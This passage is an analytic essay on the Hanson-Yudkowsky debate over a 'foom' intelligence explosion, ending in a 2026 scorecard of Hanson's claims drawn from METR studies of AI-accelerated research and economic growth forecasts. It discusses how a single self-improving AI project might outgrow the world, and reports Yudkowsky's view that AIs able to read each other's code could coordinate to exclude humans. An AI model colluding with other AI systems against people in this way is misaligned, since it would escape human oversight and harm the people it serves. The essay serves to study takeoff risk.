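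Hanson replied that if more thinking shortened the doubling time in this way, it should have done so already. The human population had tripled since 1930, but hardware doubling times had not tracked that increase. He believed they had not tracked the growing number of hardware researchers either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. This was his easy-wins argument in a form that could be tested against data.

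Yudkowsky said he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, and that the real process would also involve better minds, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He thought he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He believed it would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it," a reason nobody could check. In March 1999, he gave 2020 as his most realistic estimate for a seed AI.

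They came closest to a real exchange on 27 September. When Hanson restated the easy-wins argument, Yudkowsky answered, "Now that's the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" But Yudkowsky thought it applied to a single AI tuning its own code. He imagined programmers building a series of AIs, each of which would either reach its full potential within hours or get stuck, and he thought the programmers' changes to the basic architecture between runs would be the steps that mattered. Hanson replied that programmers also try their best ideas first, which is true but doesn't show how many good ideas there are.

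### One project against the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. By 2008 Hanson was forecasting a world economy that doubles every week to a month, so he could hardly object to speed alone. They disagreed about "foom", a hard takeoff inside a single AI project that then outgrows the rest of the world.

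That November, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to make better tools and keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing much. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

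Yudkowsky answered that human brains did take over the world. He attributed the difference mainly to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains. This is a fair reply, because the Engelbart case shows little about tools that do the thinking themselves.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead of its rivals. The gap widens if earlier wins help with later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if rivals can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. The first successful form of life apparently wiped out every other form. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor but doubted that AI projects with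 different values would share their work as readily as Engelbart shared the mouse.

A rough calculation shows how much Hanson's case against foom depends on copying. If a project with one ten-thousandth of the world's output doubles every month and nobody copies it for six months, it grows 64-fold but still has less than 1% of the world economy. If it doubles every week instead, it grows about 67-million-fold and far outproduces everyone else. Both speeds are within Hanson's own forecast for the next economy. His case therefore holds only if leaks and trade work very quickly, or if a lone project cannot grow at anything like those rates.

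Hanson believed that an isolated AI project couldn't outgrow the rest of the world, because it would lose access to the world's innovations. He expected AIs to buy and sell parts of minds, as firms now trade components. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes", and argued that the important change was that AIs could redesign what was inside them. Hanson replied that his models did include better parts, and that the ease of making them was "exactly the debate we've been having".

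They also disagreed about how humans would fare in a world of many AIs. Hanson expected the legal system to protect humans, because AIs that broke it would risk losing its protection themselves. Yudkowsky thought AIs able to inspect each other's code would easily coordinate to exclude humans.

### "The wrong graph"

Yudkowsky's main objection to Hanson's growth modes was that the same kind of optimiser, the human brain, had produced all the growth since humans appeared. Scientists had built on earlier discoveries without redesigning their own brains, but he argued that an AI that rewrote itself would be improving the optimiser too. "You are drawing the wrong graph," he told Hanson, who he thought should plot the optimisation power going in against the quality of the designs coming out. He found it absurd to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next big invention was a self-improving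 AI or a pill that added five IQ points.

Hanson replied that his forecast averaged over the possible next innovations. He also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as the next most important changes. Hanson doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. These are good objections to Yudkowsky's reading of history, but history has no example of a self-rewriting mind, so they don't show what one would do.

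Yudkowsky had a better argument about diminishing returns. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors, and successive improvements in their brains don't seem to have taken exponentially longer. Human brains are also very similar in design to chimp brains, yet humans are far more powerful, so he thought that small improvements in design must bring large gains in power.

Hanson drew the opposite conclusion from the same similarity. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he argued that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Once brains pass the threshold for culture, knowledge accumulates without much further change in the brain. If he is right, the chimp comparison shows the value of a society but is little evidence of how quickly an isolated mind can improve.

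Yudkowsky's argument about speed was much weaker. He wrote that an AI which fooms at all will probably do so in "less than a week or more than a century". He reasoned that the range between a week and a century is small on a scale from the shortest meaningful time to the age of the universe, so landing in it would be a coincidence. He himself called this "a pretty naive version". The argument omits the time an AI may have to wait for experiments, factories and customers, which often take months or years.

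### Architecture or knowledge?

Hanson defended CYC again in December 2008. Lenat thought AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so people must first enter enough knowledge by hand for a system to read and learn by itself. Hanson found this plausible. If Lenat was right, a brilliant new architecture would not be enough for a foom, because the AI would still lack millions of facts. Hanson admitted that CYC held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little hope of human-level AI soon.

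Yudkowsky thought an AI should be able to generate specific knowledge from general principles instead of being told it. He took Hanson's fondness for CYC as a sign that they had "extremely different pictures of how intelligence works".

Hanson was right that an AI needs to know a great deal, but he backed the wrong way of teaching it. He expected AIs to be able to use CYC well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary text.

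Both men were tired of the debate by December. Yudkowsky wrote that he felt "burned on this conversation" and doubted that they would finish it. They debated the same themes in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011, according to LessWrong's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

### Feedback, but for everyone

In 2014, Hanson returned to foom in a review of *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asked how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined. He granted that better software may help people write better software, but argued that the project gains no lead if that feedback works about as well outside it as inside. Secrecy would stop others from copying the project's work but also deprive it of revenue.

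This is the strongest form of Hanson's case because it no longer depends on easy improvements running out. He would still be right if Good's intelligence explosion happened, as long as it happened across the whole economy.

Hanson also argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised modules, so there is no single place to improve it. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between two reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He could imagine a sudden gain only from brain emulations (ems). An emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so the last step could add a lot of value at once.

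In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compared foom to a "super-villain comic book plot" and gave fifteen arguments against it in one paragraph. One reader complained that the cited research was much weaker than Hanson's assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. Another reader, the AI writer J. Storrs Hall, thought Hanson was probably right about foom but wrong to expect ems before ordinary AI. Hall predicted that AI would attract a lot of money and talent once it started to work, and that the results would attract more of both.

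### Why Hanson wanted to wait

By 2019, Hanson was framing the question in terms of "lumpiness", or how much of the total progress comes in a few big steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. If the average wait is two centuries and AI arrives in a single big step, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it takes thousands of small steps, it will arrive at roughly the expected time and give plenty of warning.

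Hanson cited other innovations as evidence that progress is not very lumpy. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but said it was no bigger than earlier ones in computing.

All this supports gradual progress, which can still be fast. Hanson's estimate of a century came from his informal survey of veteran AI researchers. He dismissed their more direct forecasts of 40 or 50 years, partly because people asked when most workers would lose their jobs gave dates about twice as distant. That inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the longer answer is right.

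Hanson thought AI was so far off that it was too early to put much effort into its risks. He compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to solve social media addiction or nuclear war. He also worried that early alarms would teach the public to ignore later ones. But he accepted that building a research field makes sense if it takes about as long as the time remaining, so his advice to wait depends on his timeline.

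By 2022, few people were arguing with him. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) wrote that the conversation about AI risk had grown much larger but that he seemed "no longer part of it".

ChatGPT did not change Hanson's mind. In *AI risk, again*, published in March 2023, he predicted that some time in the next few centuries the economy would go through a transition lasting about a decade, and then double every few months or faster (Hanson, 2023). He now thought AI was the most likely cause, perhaps as ems but perhaps in "more alien forms". He argued that a decade would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal dangerous behaviour.

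Hanson treated control of AIs as a version of an old problem. Managers and politicians already take more than their share from the people they serve, but competition keeps the losses tolerable. He thought AIs might make those losses two or four times larger, but that humans would still have "a rich and growing future". He gave no evidence for these figures, and his argument assumes that no single AI venture becomes too powerful for competition to restrain. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about that assumption.

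In 2019 Hanson said foom "wasn't a zero probability scenario", and in 2023 he called it "logically possible" but complained that many people gave it far too much credence. Those descriptions could fit a probability of one in a thousand or one in twenty, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to prepare. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for *Quillette*, he added that very lumpy advances, broadly useful technologies and long-kept secrets are each rare. But one reader pointed out that an AI able to improve itself might be both a very lumpy advance and a broadly useful technology, which would make the combination more likely than it sounds.

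### Insurance against robots

Hanson did want people to prepare for losing their jobs. In *Robots took most jobs insurance*, he proposed splitting ordinary investments, such as global index funds, into two assets. One pays out only if automation suddenly takes most jobs, which he suggested defining as a fall in labour force participation from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. The other pays out only if that doesn't happen by a set date. Workers would buy the first and investors the second, and the prices would show how likely traders think mass job loss is.

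Hanson estimated that if the risk is 1% a year, insuring a $30,000 wage costs about $300 a year, but that covers only one year of lost wages. Replacing the wage permanently at a 5% return takes $600,000 in assets, so the insurance costs about $6,000 a year. If returns rose to 45%, the growth rate in Hanson's 1998 model of machine labour, about $67,000 in assets would be enough, and the insurance would cost about $670 a year.

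The plan suits Hanson's kind of explosion, in which markets and property survive and investors get rich. It would do little for anyone if a single AI took over the world.

| Argument | Fate after 1998 |
|---|---|
| Easy wins come first | Kept, but less central: by 2014 he allowed for feedback if rivals share it |
| Growth is social | Sharpened: can one project out-innovate the world? |
| Most gains are small | Sharpened into "lumpiness", with evidence from citations and locomotives |
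| Breakthroughs raise growth rates, not levels | Kept, as the basis of his growth forecast |
| CYC shows the need for hand-entered knowledge | Defended in 2008, absent from his 2014 and 2016 cases against foom |
| Leaks and trade keep rivals close | Added in 2008 |
| It is too early to work on AI risk | Added by 2019 |
| Workers should insure against automation | Added |

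## Which of his claims have held up by the end of 2026?

Hanson has been right about the economy so far and wrong about how AI would arrive. His central argument, about self-improvement, is still open.

Each claim below is marked as borne out, contradicted, mixed or undecided, and the test depends on the kind of claim. A dated forecast succeeds or fails when its date arrives. A causal claim, such as that faster computers don't speed up economic growth, can be judged only for the conditions people have observed. A complaint that Vinge left out an argument is fair if he did leave it out, even if Vinge turns out to be right.

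### Rising difficulty

Hanson's claim that improvements get harder has held up. In 1998 he asked the Extropians list for figures on how many people were improving computer hardware. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published some in 2020 and found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

That allows a rough estimate of b, the number that determines whether the lone engineer's intelligence explodes. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the period, a two-million-fold gain. If better chips didn't help their designers at all, an 18-fold rise in effort makes b about 0.2, well within the explosive range. If designers sped up in proportion to their chips, b is about 1.2, and growth slows down. The true value is somewhere between the two, but these figures aren't enough to narrow it further.

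AI research is a more direct test, because AI tools have recently started to do the researcher's job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the tools of early 2025 still slowed experienced programmers by 20%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a follow-up study went wrong partly because many developers wouldn't take part if it meant working without AI.

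By late 2026 the comparison was between people using one AI and people using another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the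 current speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A cruder measure supports the same conclusion. METR also tracks the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones puts this length at 9 seconds in 2020, 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by mid-2026. By these figures, the doubling time fell from about eight months to four.

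Does this refute Hanson? Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, did a calculation in which the easy wins run out exactly as he said. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she started from the doubled pace and worked backwards:

1. Growth in computing power hasn't sped up, so better algorithms must account for the whole gain, and researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast.
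2. Finding them takes both labour and computer experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. So roughly ten times the labour yields twice the progress, a steeply diminishing return. But AI can supply ten times the labour, and a better AI can supply more, which is a problem for Hanson's argument.

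Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, broke that loop into stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He thought the evidence ruled out the view that extra labour is nearly useless when the supply of computers is fixed. But a shortage of computers could still limit progress later, and he thought an intelligence explosion "could go either way".

Hanson's claim that improvements get harder has held up, but it is still undecided whether they get harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. A single doubling of the pace of progress is consistent with either outcome. If AI has given research a one-time push, progress will stay at about twice the old rate, but if each gain speeds up further research, the rate will double again in less time.

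### Growth since 1998

World output grew by about 3.5% a year between 1998 and 2024. American output grew by a little over 2% a year, more slowly than in the previous half-century, even though broadband, smartphones and cloud computing spread during this period. This fits Hanson's argument that a better tool raises output once without changing its growth rate.

AI has not yet sped up world economic growth. Stan (2026) reported in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* that the head of the International Monetary Fund believed AI spending was holding growth up. But that money goes into building AI, and is little evidence of what AI then produces. According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America put AI's effect on productivity so far at 0.1%, but predicted that the eventual boom could be ten times larger.

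Jones, who took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, explains the pattern with "weak links". Production needs many tasks, and the slowest ones limit the rest. In a simple version of his model, if tasks that take a share s of all spending become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s)

Software is about 2% of the American economy, as Conversable Economist (2026) notes, so unlimited free software would give the economy a one-time boost of about 2%. Automating a third of spending would make it 50% bigger. The gain grows without limit only as the automated share of spending approaches 100%. Hanson made much the same point in June 1998, using nearly free electricity as his example.

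The light bulb raised output per hour until everyone had one, and then its effect on growth faded. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast it with inventions that have longer-lived effects, including tools such as the microscope that help people make further discoveries. If AI is like the microscope, its effect on growth would outlast the one-time jump, and Hanson's argument could fail.

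Forecasters disagree about how much AI will raise economic growth. At the low end, the vice-president of the European Central Bank expects AI to add at most 0.4 percentage points a year to euro-area productivity growth, according to Business AM's *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen* (2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, and experts expected about 4% even if AI progress is rapid.

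The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think growth of 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and anything above 10% is extremely unlikely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they accept that growth explodes in a textbook model once machines replace labour, but argue that this requires several conditions at once, including automation across the whole economy and customers who keep spending mostly on what machines make. They have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

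Moll and Imas contrast them with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30% or more. A model from the research group Epoch AI gives growth above 20% once AI has automated just 30% of economically useful tasks. Hanson agrees with Jones in his essay, but his 1998 model of machine labour gives growth of 45%.

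None of this tests Vinge's view much, because he predicted rapid change after someone created superhuman intelligence. Both he and Hanson would expect ordinary growth until then. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra describes a fast-takeoff view on which AI improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes. If that view is right, growth statistics would look normal almost until the end of the takeoff. The evidence so far supports Hanson's claim for tools that people use, but doesn't settle it for machines that replace people.

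### The gaps between developers

Hanson's case against foom depends on rivals keeping up, and so far no AI project has outgrown the rest of the world. The leading AI companies are still a small part of an economy growing at its usual pace.

METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from about 1.9 times the old pace to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offered two mundane explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks.

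Still, a lead of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, a rival that stays three months behind is twice as far behind in ability. Public comparisons also miss the models that labs keep to themselves. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and Hanson's argument relies on that kind of information leaking. His claim has held up so far, with a handful of companies in the lead.

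### CYC and the big wins

Lenat's team worked on CYC for almost forty years and entered tens of millions of facts and rules by hand, but CYC never became able to educate itself by reading. Language models gained that ability by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of ordinary text, which contradicts the idea that people must first enter the knowledge by hand.

Yudkowsky was only partly right. He correctly included neural nets in his 1998 list of big wins. (Peter McCluskey, another member of the mailing list, replied that it was "still pretty hard to prove" they had helped AI at all.) But Yudkowsky expected programmers to design a mind that could work out specific knowledge from general principles. Instead, a fairly simple learning method worked when given vast amounts of data and computing power.

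Hanson's claim that AI would advance through many small insights has a mixed record. Jones cites an estimate that the effective computing power behind AI models grows about tenfold a year, fourfold from more and better chips and 2.5-fold from better algorithms. Counted in doublings, chips account for 60% of that growth and algorithms for 40%. The algorithmic gains look most like Hanson's picture, since labs keep adding one improvement on top of another. The larger share comes from hardware, on which Vinge based his dates.

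### Brain emulation

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or come close. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and modellers are still trying to reproduce its behaviour faithfully. In October 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each cell affects the next.

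Hanson expected ems to arrive before ordinary AI could do nearly all human work. Ordinary AI can't do that yet, so the order is undecided, but ems are now very unlikely to come first. He based his prediction on veteran researchers' impressions of slow, steady progress. Those impressions have not held up, since AI then went from 11-minute tasks to 12-hour ones in two years.

### Understanding other minds

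Hanson argued that people could understand the general nature of minds very different from their own. Today's AI models partly support this claim, because researchers know how the models are built and trained and can explain it to any patient listener.

That is general understanding of the kind Hanson had in mind. But the same researchers can inspect every number inside a model and still can't fully explain how it reaches a particular answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even measuring what the models can do is becoming more difficult. The record on Hanson's claim is therefore mixed, and Vinge's claim about minds far beyond ours is still untested because today's models aren't superhuman across the board.

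### Dates and signs

The range Vinge gave for superhuman intelligence ends in 2030, so his forecast is still undecided, but it looks far better than it did in 1998. AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins from their amino-acid sequences, work that won two of the people behind it a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Jones notes that AI agents also write software and prove theorems, and he thinks that in ten years they may do almost everything a skilled person does at a computer.

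"Some Skepticism" gave no date for AI, so Vinge's dates can't prove it wrong. Hanson complained that Vinge hadn't supported his timing. That complaint holds up for the speed of change after superhuman AI, because Vinge offered only the comparison with animals. It is less fair about when AI would arrive, because Vinge's argument from hardware was crude, but hardware turned out to matter a great deal.

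Hanson's own forecast did worse. In September 1998, his median forecast, based on growth modes, was that the world economy would double every one to two years from around 2025. At 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Vinge's 1998 signs have a better record than one might expect:

- **Biological methods.** He said to watch for engineers giving up deterministic design on very powerful hardware. They have: they train neural networks instead of writing out the rules. He also suggested that by about 2008 to 2013 the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms, which was too early.
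- **Murphy's Counterpoint.** METR's task length supplies the measure of software's abilities that Vinge lacked. In two years it grew about 65-fold while training hardware grew about 16-fold. Better algorithms helped, but this is nothing like a logarithm.
- **No shortage of researchers.** If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, AI is already supplying labour that Anthropic couldn't have hired. But it rests on a chain of assumptions, and the company still needs human researchers.
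- **Permanent job losses.** Brookings calls the early findings on AI and jobs "weak signals", since new technologies often take years to show up in employment data.

### The marks

| Claim | Kind | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements get harder as easy wins run out | Causal | Borne out |
| Rising difficulty prevents an intelligence explosion | Causal | Undecided |
| Better tools raise output once, not its growth rate | Causal | Borne out for tools, undecided for machines that replace people |
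| No single project outgrows the rest | Causal | Borne out so far |
| Progress in AI comes from many small insights | Causal | Mixed |
| People must first enter an AI's knowledge by hand | Causal | Contradicted |
| Ems arrive before ordinary AI can do most work | Forecast of order | Undecided, likely to fail |
| Humans can understand the general nature of other minds | Causal | Mixed |
| The world economy doubles every one to two years from about 2025 | Dated forecast | Contradicted |
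| Vinge gave no good argument for the speed of change | Complaint | Borne out |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence by 2030 | Dated forecast | Undecided |
| Vinge's sign: biological methods replace deterministic design | Sign | Borne out |
| Vinge's sign: Murphy's Counterpoint fails | Sign | Borne out on task length |
| Vinge's sign: research groups stop running short of people | Sign | Mixed |
| Vinge's sign: permanent technological unemployment | Sign | Undecided |

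People would argue most about the second row. A critic of Hanson could already mark it as contradicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's assessment as showing no strong diminishing returns, and Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A defender would answer that ten times the labour for twice the progress is a diminishing return by any standard, that the low end of METR's range is barely an acceleration, and that outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

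Defenders would say Hanson's growth claim has held up without qualification, because growth statistics have stayed ordinary for 28 more years. Critics would remove the claim from the table, because nobody has yet run an economy on machines that replace people. They would also mark his forecast of ems (brain emulations) as contradicted today. Defenders could reply that the growth forecast never needed ems, only workers that a factory can copy, and that the missed date was a median, so half the probability was always on later dates.
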